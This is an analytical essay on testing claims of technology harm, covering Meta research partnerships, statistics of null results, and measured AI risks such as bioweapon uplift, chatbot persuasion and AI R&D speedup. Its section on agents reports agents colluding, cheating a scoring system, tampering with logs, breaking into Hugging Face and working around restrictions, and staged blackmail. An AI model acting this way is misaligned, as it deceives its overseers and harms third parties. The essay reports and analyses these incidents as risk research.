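Companies decide much of what outsiders can study. Michael Wagner, who spent more than 500 hours observing the Meta election project, described the arrangement as "independence by permission". He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics never had the raw data on individual users and that Meta refused to let them invent new kinds of feeds to test. Meta's researchers expected the feed and deactivation experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. Wagner notes that this could have an innocent explanation, since experiments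 are the quickest to analyze.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that companies also influence results through the standard of proof. For example, net votes for Donald Trump fell by about 2.6 per 100 people among those who deactivated Facebook. The *p*-value was 0.015, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 1.5 percent of the time. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, it rose to 0.076, above the 0.05 limit for significance. Yet Meta's researchers had used a looser limit of 0.1 in a study that reported benefits to well-being. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, but companies should not apply a stricter rule to harms than to benefits.

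Some studies are almost certain to find no effect because of the data they use. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a project in which Meta gives four laboratories data on teenage users but forbids them to request the content those teenagers saw. According to Meta's internal research, material close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3 percent for other teenagers. The laboratories will not be able to detect harm from such material because they will not know who saw it.

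Selective publication weakens the evidence from even a powerful study. Suppose a company privately runs ten studies, each with 90 percent power, and publishes only one, which found no effect. The chance that at least one of the ten would find no effect is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, if the harm is real, and nearly 100 percent if it is not. A reader who initially thought the harm 30 percent likely should therefore lower that probability only to about 22 percent, rather than the 4 percent that a single study would justify. Events like Project Mercury, the research that Meta allegedly stopped after it found harm, make readers suspect this kind of selection.

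That calculation does not apply to the 2020 election studies, because the academics registered their plans in advance and Meta could not block publication. Skeptics can also cite experiments run without the companies' help, on X and on a copy of YouTube, which found small effects or none on several of the same outcomes. A company's motive to hide harm is a reason to want independent evidence, but it is not evidence of how much harm there is.

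### Faster evidence

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A London inquest partly blamed online content, yet scientists are still debating whether and how such content harms people. Orben and Matias propose several ways to get answers sooner, according to a University of Cambridge summary. Governments or charities could set up registries where the public reports harms, as some already do for polluted rivers and car crashes. Panels of experts or affected people could decide how much evidence is enough to start testing a remedy, a standard Orben and Matias call "minimum viable evidence". The panels would require less evidence if a company obstructed research. Researchers would test remedies while still investigating the cause.

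A registry could supply the cases that a case-control study needs, but it could not show how common a harm is, because reports increase with publicity and nobody knows how many victims don't report. People also cannot report harms they don't notice. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* mentions customers who do not know they are paying more than others for the same service.

Testing remedies early is the strongest of these ideas. If turning off automatic play improves teenagers' sleep, researchers have found a remedy and learned something about the cause. A temporary trial is also easy to reverse, so it can rest on weaker evidence than a ban, where skeptics may reasonably worry that any scare could force changes on a product. Lowering the standard of evidence for an uncooperative company may persuade it to share data, but it doesn't make the harm more likely to be real.

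### When every null has an excuse

Objections to a null result can each be sound and still, together, make a claim untestable. Suppose a critic says that Clipper makes girls depressed. A six-week trial finds no effect, and the critic replies that six weeks is too short. A two-year trial finds no effect, and the critic says the girls' friends were still using the app. Researchers remove Clipper from whole schools and again find no effect, and the critic says that the feed has changed since, that only a few girls suffer, or that the company influenced the questions. If no result could count against the critic's claim about Clipper, evidence can't support it either.

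By Bayes' rule, if a study would return a null 95 percent of the time whether or not the harm is real, its null is no evidence either way. Neither is a positive result, which would occur 5 percent of the time in both cases. Critics who say that month-long experiments can reveal nothing about well-being therefore cannot cite the month-long Facebook experiment of 2018, which found a small improvement among people who quit, as evidence of harm.

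Critics can make the milder claim that such experiments are weak. With 10 percent power, a positive result raises the probability of harm from 30 to 46 percent, while a null lowers it by only one point. Readers can therefore reasonably give a surprising positive more weight than a null. But one positive result in 20 such studies is what chance alone would produce, so it should carry little weight.

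Critics can also switch to a narrower claim, as long as they admit the change. "Clipper harms girls who have already had an eating disorder" may be true even if "Clipper harms girls" is false. But it is a new claim, and evidence about girls in general does little to support it.

Munger asks which claims people made before the Meta studies that they can no longer make. The question is hard to answer because few critics had said what they expected the studies to find. Anyone who defends a claim of harm can avoid this problem by specifying beforehand what results they expect.

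| What to state in advance | Example for Clipper |
|---|---|
| Who suffers | Girls aged 12 to 15 who use the app daily |
| What happens to them | A doctor diagnoses an eating disorder |
| How large the effect is | Cases rise from 1 to 3 per 1,000 girls |
| How long it takes | Two years |
| How much depends on friends | Half of the increase disappears if a girl quits alone |
| Which versions of the product count | Any feed that ranks videos by expected viewing time |
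| What would refute the claim | A trial of girls quitting alone that rules out a difference of 1 case per 1,000 |

These details determine what kind of study to run. If girls quit alone, the trial has to detect the difference between 2 and 3 cases per 1,000, which takes about 39,000 girls in each group. If whole schools give up the app, the trial should show the full difference between 1 and 3 cases per 1,000. That takes about 7,800 girls in each group, or somewhat more because girls at the same school resemble one another.

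Skeptics, too, need to name in advance the smallest increase they would accept as a real harm. Otherwise they can dismiss any effect as too small to matter.

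## AI risk claims that have been measured

Researchers have begun to test warnings about AI much as they tested warnings about feeds and phones. Many start from a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a harm, with which capability, by which steps and against which defenses. For four claims, there are enough studies or incidents to check some of the steps.

| Claim | Steps it needs |
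|---|---|
| Chatbots will help amateurs make biological weapons | A model knows the science, a novice gets usable help from it, the help carries over to laboratory work, and the novice obtains materials, avoids detection and causes an outbreak |
| Chatbots will manipulate elections | A conversation changes people's opinions, the change lasts and affects what they do, many people have such conversations, and the effects do not cancel out |
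| AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) will deceive their developers and escape control | Agents act against their developers' wishes, they do so outside staged tests, they have lasting aims of their own, and defenses fail to prevent serious harm |
| AI will speed up AI research faster than safeguards can adapt | AI speeds up individual researchers, whole companies improve their models faster, and safety work falls behind |

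Most of the evidence concerns what AI systems can do under test, and much less of it concerns what follows in ordinary use.

### Help with biological weapons

The concern is uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available tools, such as a search engine. The first well-known studies appeared in January 2024. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had small teams plan a biological attack with or without a chatbot, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave planning questions to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies tested only planning, not laboratory work.

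Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a much more realistic test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, their research group, Active Site, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading chatbots of the time, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 used the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus.

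Four novices with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks. Before the trial, biologists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. By a rough calculation, the plausible effect of AI ranges from about 9 points worse to 6 points better, which rules out the 15-point gain they expected. The result does not rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' ratio of 2.25. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds.

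Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the work into 22 stages, and a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached each stage but one. AI therefore probably helped novices somewhat, but much less than the forecasters expected.

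AI helped novices far more with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems of the kind companies use to judge whether a model is dangerous. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI outscored human experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

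The two studies used models of the same generation, so better AI cannot explain the gap. Experts had already formulated the test problems, whereas a novice at a laboratory bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and recognize a bad answer. Laboratory work also requires some physical skill. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

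The time allowed may matter too. Zhang and colleagues allowed at most 13 hours for a task, while the laboratory novices had eight weeks, long enough for people without AI to find much of the same information. The AI group succeeded at one of the laboratory tasks about six days sooner, an advantage that may not change who has finished by the end of the eight weeks.

The laboratory result could also understate how much AI helps someone who uses it well. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. And a trial with 77 AI users cannot show what the most talented novice in a thousand, or a trained biologist, could do with AI.

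Companies had tightened their safeguards before either study appeared. Anthropic ran its own small trials of Claude Opus 4, which according to Zhang and colleagues showed notable uplift on acquiring bioweapons and contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter protections in May 2025. Anthropic said at the time that it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, but had not established that it was. OpenAI gave a similar reason two months later for stronger safeguards on its ChatGPT agent. Such caution is defensible because a filter does little harm compared with an epidemic. But the safeguards are therefore not evidence that the models gave dangerous help. Their existence doesn't show that they work either, and about 90 percent of the participants in the computer study reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

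Chatbots from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work less than had been claimed. The claim that chatbots help them greatly has not been tested on models from late 2026. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and no experiment could safely test the release of a weapon.

### Political persuasion by chatbots

Experiments leave little doubt that a chatbot can change political opinions during a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 issues with one of 19 models. Compared with a control group, people moved an average of 9.4 points toward the model's side on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that a model using all the best techniques would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.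 When they contacted some participants again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

Giving the models personal information about the participants increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points, which is further evidence against the theory behind Cambridge Analytica. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked much better, but it made the models less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to explain the increase in persuasion, however, because another model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent information.

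In a *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for real candidates. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that two months before the 2024 American election, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect lasted a month, and puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

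The claim is about actions as well as opinions, since an election depends on what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A study that measures only opinions could therefore miss a chatbot's ability to mobilize supporters.

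All these participants were in paid studies, and nobody had shown how often people would have such a conversation otherwise. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD). Other users had an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks, then a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them about basic income. That conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

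The comparison somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If that effect faded as it did in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, still four times the effect of the hidden persuasion.

The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that steered people toward economic topics. But this explains only part of the weak effect. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If each of them had been persuaded as much as in an open conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.18 SD, five times what the researchers found, so a passing remark evidently persuades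 much less than a sustained argument.

A company that pushed harder would risk discovery. Even this restrained version made users slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it. Users who notice may also be harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a chatbot loses influence when people think it is politically biased.

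Data on ordinary use also suggest that AI has few opportunities to persuade people about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for late September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that only 3 percent of political conversations ended in advice, although the share of conversations about politics was about a fifth higher in states that held primaries in May.

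An experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that a company could sway public opinion much less than claimed by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions. The hidden persuasion would have changed a vote on basic income by about one percentage point. That estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though a shift of that size would matter in a very close race. The researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, so they expect smaller effects on more divisive ones. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be persuasive.

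Campaigns could also start the conversation themselves instead of waiting for voters to bring up politics. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), some campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Getting attention was the main obstacle for election deepfakes in 2024, and it may be here too. No one has measured how many voters reply to such messages and keep talking long enough to change their minds.

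### Agents that act against their developers' wishes

Some AI safety researchers fear that a system will scheme, meaning it will covertly and strategically pursue goals its developers did not intend. Much of the early evidence came from staged scenarios. In those run by Anthropic, leading models sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. The best-known chimpanzee, Nim, learned many signs, but his trainer, Herbert Terrace, later concluded from videotapes that Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers. Researchers who prompt a model until it produces a sinister-looking message could make a similar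 mistake.

A staged test can also mislead if the model recognizes it as a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025 on scenarios that offered a chance to commit serious crimes, the model often wrote that it appeared to be in a test. The company decided that the results did not show how the model would behave in a real situation, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A model might behave better than usual because it recognizes a test, or worse because it treats the scenario as fiction.

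In an unstaged incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, examine the records. One of the investigators summarizes their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated through an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept the cheating, including by trying to tamper with logs. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined had been falsified, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI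 and Hugging Face incident*.

Anthropic disclosed that several of its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). In October the company reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of those cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic also says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it searched recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through its containment software to reach forbidden outside systems, although models had exploited mistakes in how staff had set it up.

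These incidents confirm that agents sometimes act against their developers' wishes outside staged scenarios, and that large numbers of agents can coordinate and hide their actions. They also answer part of Summerfield and colleagues' criticism, because the evidence includes logs, outside investigators and real victims.

It is still unclear whether agents have lasting aims of their own. OpenAI first said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal answers to the test, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Either way, the agents were pursuing a better score, which their task rewarded, and the findings show no plan that extended beyond the test. Summerfield and colleagues' warning about human traits also applies to the word "motive", since an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its behavior.

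The motive for the Hugging Face break-in matters for predicting what agents will do next, though it made no difference to Hugging Face. If the pressure to score well causes this behavior, developers should see less of it on tasks without a score, and better-designed tests should reduce it. If agents have aims that persist from one task to another, the behavior should also appear where it doesn't improve their score. METR has called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the causes of the worst ones, and it has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, as The Decoder reports. A count of incidents does not give a rate, because companies differ in how carefully they look for them.

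None of these incidents caused a catastrophe, so the last step of the claim is untested. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed in the summer of 2025. They judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by these models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

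### The slowdown that did not last

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial that skeptics of AI often cite. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had. This is a strong reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate how much AI helps them.

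METR began a second trial with newer tools that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| When the trial began | Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
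| August 2025 | 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later estimates is statistically significant, and both probably understate how much AI helped. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

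Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. If AI cuts two of them to one hour each, the total falls by 18 percent, from 100 hours to 82. But if the programmer withholds those two tasks from the trial, the researchers will find no saving, and people will withhold more tasks as AI becomes more useful.

METR has since compared two AI models with each other instead of comparing AI with no AI. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design lets every participant use AI, but it cannot measure how much faster they work than they would without it.

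The risk claim is about whole companies, for which the evidence is less direct. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some colleagues disagree. The inference assumes that the code's quality has not fallen, and more code does not necessarily mean more progress.

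METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check all of the reasoning.

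The evidence now favors the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but the size of the speedup is uncertain. The 19 percent slowdown was measured in 16 people using tools from early 2025, so it doesn't describe AI in general. None of these studies tested whether safety work is falling behind.

### Why findings about AI expire in one direction

When Meta changes Facebook's feed, the new version may do either more or less harm than the one researchers tested. AI models, by contrast, have become more capable with almost every release, so a finding that they cannot do something is likely to become false, while a finding that they can is likely to stay true. Developers can withdraw an old model but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

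Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average and could not match professional debaters. In the 2026 study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI was more persuasive than its human opponents, who included four world debating champions.

How long a reassuring result lasts depends on how far it was from the danger level and how fast the ability is growing. Suppose that officials would be alarmed if AI made novices *H* times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, that a trial rules out anything above *U* times, and that the true figure is multiplied by *g* every year. The reassurance then lasts this many years:

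log(H ÷ U) ÷ log(g)

The pooled estimate from the Active Site trial makes an uplift above 2.62 unlikely. If an uplift of 5 would be alarming, the result remains reassuring for about 19 months if uplift grows by half every year, or about seven months if it triples, six of which had passed when Hong and colleagues published. Both growth rates are invented, because nobody has repeated the trial with newer models to measure the real one. A second trial would provide an estimate of the growth rate as well as a newer result.

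This one-way aging applies to findings about what AI can do, but not to every step of a threat model. People may come to talk about politics with chatbots more or less often. Better training could make agents less likely to cheat even as they become more capable of it, and better filters could make a knowledgeable model less useful to a criminal. Some laboratory work will stay difficult as long as people have to do it by hand. Velez and colleagues' finding about how rarely political openings arise could therefore outlast their finding about how much one conversation persuades, but it could also go out of date in either direction, as a finding about a feed can.

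Measurement is becoming harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting more difficult to measure. When every new model scores close to 100 percent on a test, researchers can no longer use it to tell how much better one model is than the last. The developer trial also lost its comparison group because programmers would not give up AI. Researchers studying how novices manage in a laboratory without AI may soon have trouble finding volunteers willing to go eight weeks without it.

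## How to build, test and revise an AI threat model

The warnings of the 2010s were hard to test partly because they lacked details such as how many people would be harmed and by when. Anyone building an AI threat model can write those details down first and then look for evidence on each step. The worry that chatbots will sway voters on a mass scale is a good example because researchers have already measured several of the steps involved.

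### Writing down the claim

"AI will manipulate elections" does not name who will do it or how many votes will change, so hardly any result could contradict it. A testable version might read:

> Before the November 2028 US presidential election, a company will secretly make its chatbot favor one candidate. At least a fifth of voters will use the chatbot, and its bias will raise that candidate's share of the national vote by at least one percentage point.

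The actor is the company, and the capability is persuasion in conversation. The harm falls on all American voters, including those who never use the chatbot.

The claim also needs to state its assumptions about the future. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) explains that a threat model can either estimate how likely some future conditions are or take them for granted. If it takes them for granted, its probabilities apply only if those conditions occur. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median estimate was 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, but 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Quoting one of these figures without its condition could mislead readers by a factor of five.

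The next task is to split the claim into steps and say what would change each estimate. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Probability | What to measure | Lower it if | Raise it if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company secretly makes its chatbot favor a candidate | 0.10 | Answers to matched questions about both candidates | Repeated outside tests find no slant | A test or an employee reveals one |
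| Nobody exposes this before the vote | 0.50 | How fast testers notice slants planted on purpose | They find most within a week | They miss most for months |
| A fifth of voters hear the chatbot's argument | 0.20 | How many users discuss the election with it | Such conversations stay rare | Many voters start asking for advice |
| The argument raises the candidate's support among them by five points | 0.30 | Vote choices in an experiment of a month or more | The effect is under five points | The effect is five points or more |
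| Rival chatbots and campaigns do not cancel the effect | 0.70 | The slant of other popular chatbots | Others favor the opponent | Others are neutral or favor the same candidate |

A five-point gain among a fifth of voters produces the one-point overall gain in the claim. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.0021, or about 1 in 480.

The analyst also has to choose the sizes of the changes consistently. The probabilities that might follow a study, weighted by how likely each result is, must average out to the probability held now. Suppose the analyst sees a 25 percent chance that an experiment will find an effect of five points or more, and would then raise the fourth step to 0.75. A smaller effect must then lower it to 0.15:

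0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.30

An analyst who would raise the estimate from 0.30 after a large effect should also lower it after a small one. Otherwise, no experiment could ever weaken the claim.

### Revising the estimate

Suppose the analyst wrote the table before Velez and colleagues published their experiment with a secretly instructed chatbot. The instruction led only about half of the targeted users to hear the argument, so the estimated one-percentage-point change in votes implies a change of about two points among those who heard it. Because that is under five points, the analyst lowers the fourth step to 0.15.

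The experiment also affects the probability of the third step. If only half of a chatbot's users hear its argument, 40 percent of voters must use the chatbot for the argument to reach a fifth of the electorate. The analyst might therefore halve the step's probability from 0.20 to 0.10. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps now gives about 0.0005, or 1 in 1,900.

This revision is open to challenge because the estimate for votes was imprecise and concerned an unfamiliar policy, not a presidential candidate. The analyst should reconsider it if someone tests a model trained to persuade. Findings about what AI cannot do tend to become outdated, so the analyst should set a date to review the estimate even if no new study appears.

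### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

If a threat model has five steps that must all happen, a probability of 0.7 for each gives a total of about 0.17, while 0.9 for each gives about 0.59. Many people would call both 0.7 and 0.9 "likely", so two analysts who seem to agree about every step can reach very different conclusions. Vivid stories can also mislead, because each added detail makes the story easier to picture but is one more thing that has to happen.

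Multiplication can understate a risk as well. One reason is that steps may share a cause. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that Americans come to trust chatbots for voting advice. If they do, the steps about reach and persuasion each have a probability of 0.8, and if they don't, each has a probability of 0.1. Averaged over both possibilities, each step has a probability of 0.31, and multiplying these averages gives about 0.10. But the chance that both happen is about 0.20, twice as high:

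0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.20

The mistake disappears if the second probability is conditional on the first step having happened, as in the table, but people often forget this when they estimate steps one at a time. A shared cause can also make one step more likely and another less likely. For example, a company that pushes its candidate harder persuades more users but is more likely to get caught.

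Turning amounts into yes-or-no steps also leaves out some possibilities. If 40 percent of voters heard the argument and it raised the candidate's support among them by 2.5 points, the candidate would still gain one point overall. In the table, this would count as a failure at the fourth step.

The most serious omission may be another route to the same harm, in which a campaign openly uses chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a campaign tries this nationally, a 5 percent chance that it gets a tenth of voters into a real conversation, a 10 percent chance that these conversations shift their votes by ten points and the shift lasts until election day, and a 40 percent chance that the other side fails to cancel the effect. The product is 0.0012, more than twice the revised figure for the secret route, so anyone reassured by an analysis of the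 company alone would have missed the more likely route.

Harms from AI can also make one another worse, which Bales describes as a "polycrisis". An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute uses Hurricane Katrina to criticize risk assessments that examine one component at a time. After the storm, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but poor public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay recommends starting from the harm and working backwards to everything that could produce it. For elections, this would include the campaign's text messages, which an analyst who started with a company's chatbot might never consider.

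A single probability also doesn't show how much anyone knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die on which you have seen one star and two blank sides. At least one side has a star, and up to four could. If you judge only by the three sides you have seen, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. Lohn recommends recording the strength of the evidence for and against an outcome as two separate numbers, along with a third for the remaining ignorance, so that the three add up to one.

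For the first step in the election example, the analyst might write 0.02 for, 0.18 against and 0.80 unknown. Ignoring the unknown part gives 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or the 0.10 in the table. The original 0.30 for the fourth step might come from 0.24 for, 0.56 against and only 0.20 unknown. A single leaked document could completely change the first estimate, but it would take a good experiment to shift the fourth much. The three numbers therefore help the analyst see where research is most useful, though a decision-maker will still need a best guess.

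### Rival explanations and comparison cases

An analyst should also ask what else could produce the same evidence. If users of one chatbot swing towards a candidate, the chatbot may have persuaded them, or that candidate's supporters may have chosen the chatbot. Surveys of teenagers and social media have the same problem. Comparing users' opinions before and after the chatbot's slant began would help, if researchers had recorded the earlier opinions.

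Even an experiment may not show why a chatbot persuades people. Its facts and arguments may be good, or people may trust a machine to be neutral. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who believed they were debating an AI moved closer to their opponent's view than people who believed they were debating a human. That was only a correlation, and people may have decided they were talking to an AI because they found their opponent convincing. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that conversations with an AI reduced those beliefs even when people thought it was human, which favors the explanation based on arguments. The choice of defense depends on which explanation is right. Exposing a chatbot's slant should weaken its effect if it persuades people mainly because they trust it to be neutral, but a label that says "AI" will not protect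 voters much if its arguments are the main reason.

Comparisons with earlier technologies are useful only if the analyst chooses them before knowing which answer they support. Someone who picks Cambridge Analytica, the Russian accounts on Twitter and the Facebook ads of 2020 will expect chatbots to have little effect on votes, while someone who picks X's feed algorithm and Facebook's message to voters in the United States will expect a larger effect. A better method is to first state a rule for choosing cases, such as "every case in which a company changed its own product for millions of users and researchers measured political opinions or votes".

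That rule excludes Cambridge Analytica, which did not control Facebook, and includes the voting message, which got people to vote without changing their views. The table omits a similar possible route, in which a company's chatbot reminds only one candidate's supporters to vote.

### Getting opponents to design the test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on a test that both sides consider fair. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a related project from 2023, in which 22 people spent eight weeks trying to learn why they disagreed. Eleven were experts concerned about AI. The other eleven were skeptics, two of them experts and nine "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause human extinction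 or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median skeptic put it at 0.1 percent. At the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 percent.

Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk.

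The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups. The groups disagreed more deeply in their starting assumptions. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of reasoning, while concerned participants thought of the species that died out after humans arrived. Much of the dispute was also about timing, since the two groups gave similar probabilities, 30 and 40 percent, to a wider set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years.

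The project had only 22 participants, and its funder, Open Philanthropy, had helped to find the concerned ones. In a separate tournament, superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so track records don't show whom to believe either.

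Adversarial collaboration is more likely to succeed on questions that one experiment can answer. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a survey of 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. Most found the work harder than usual but thought the results were better. They rarely abandoned their theories, and one said that people do not change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody who had given up on a project replied, so the survey probably makes the method look more successful than it is.

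Chatbot persuasion suits the method because an experiment takes months rather than decades. A worried researcher could choose the model and train it to persuade, and a skeptic could choose the voters and the issue. Before starting, both would agree in writing that an effect under five points counts against the claim.

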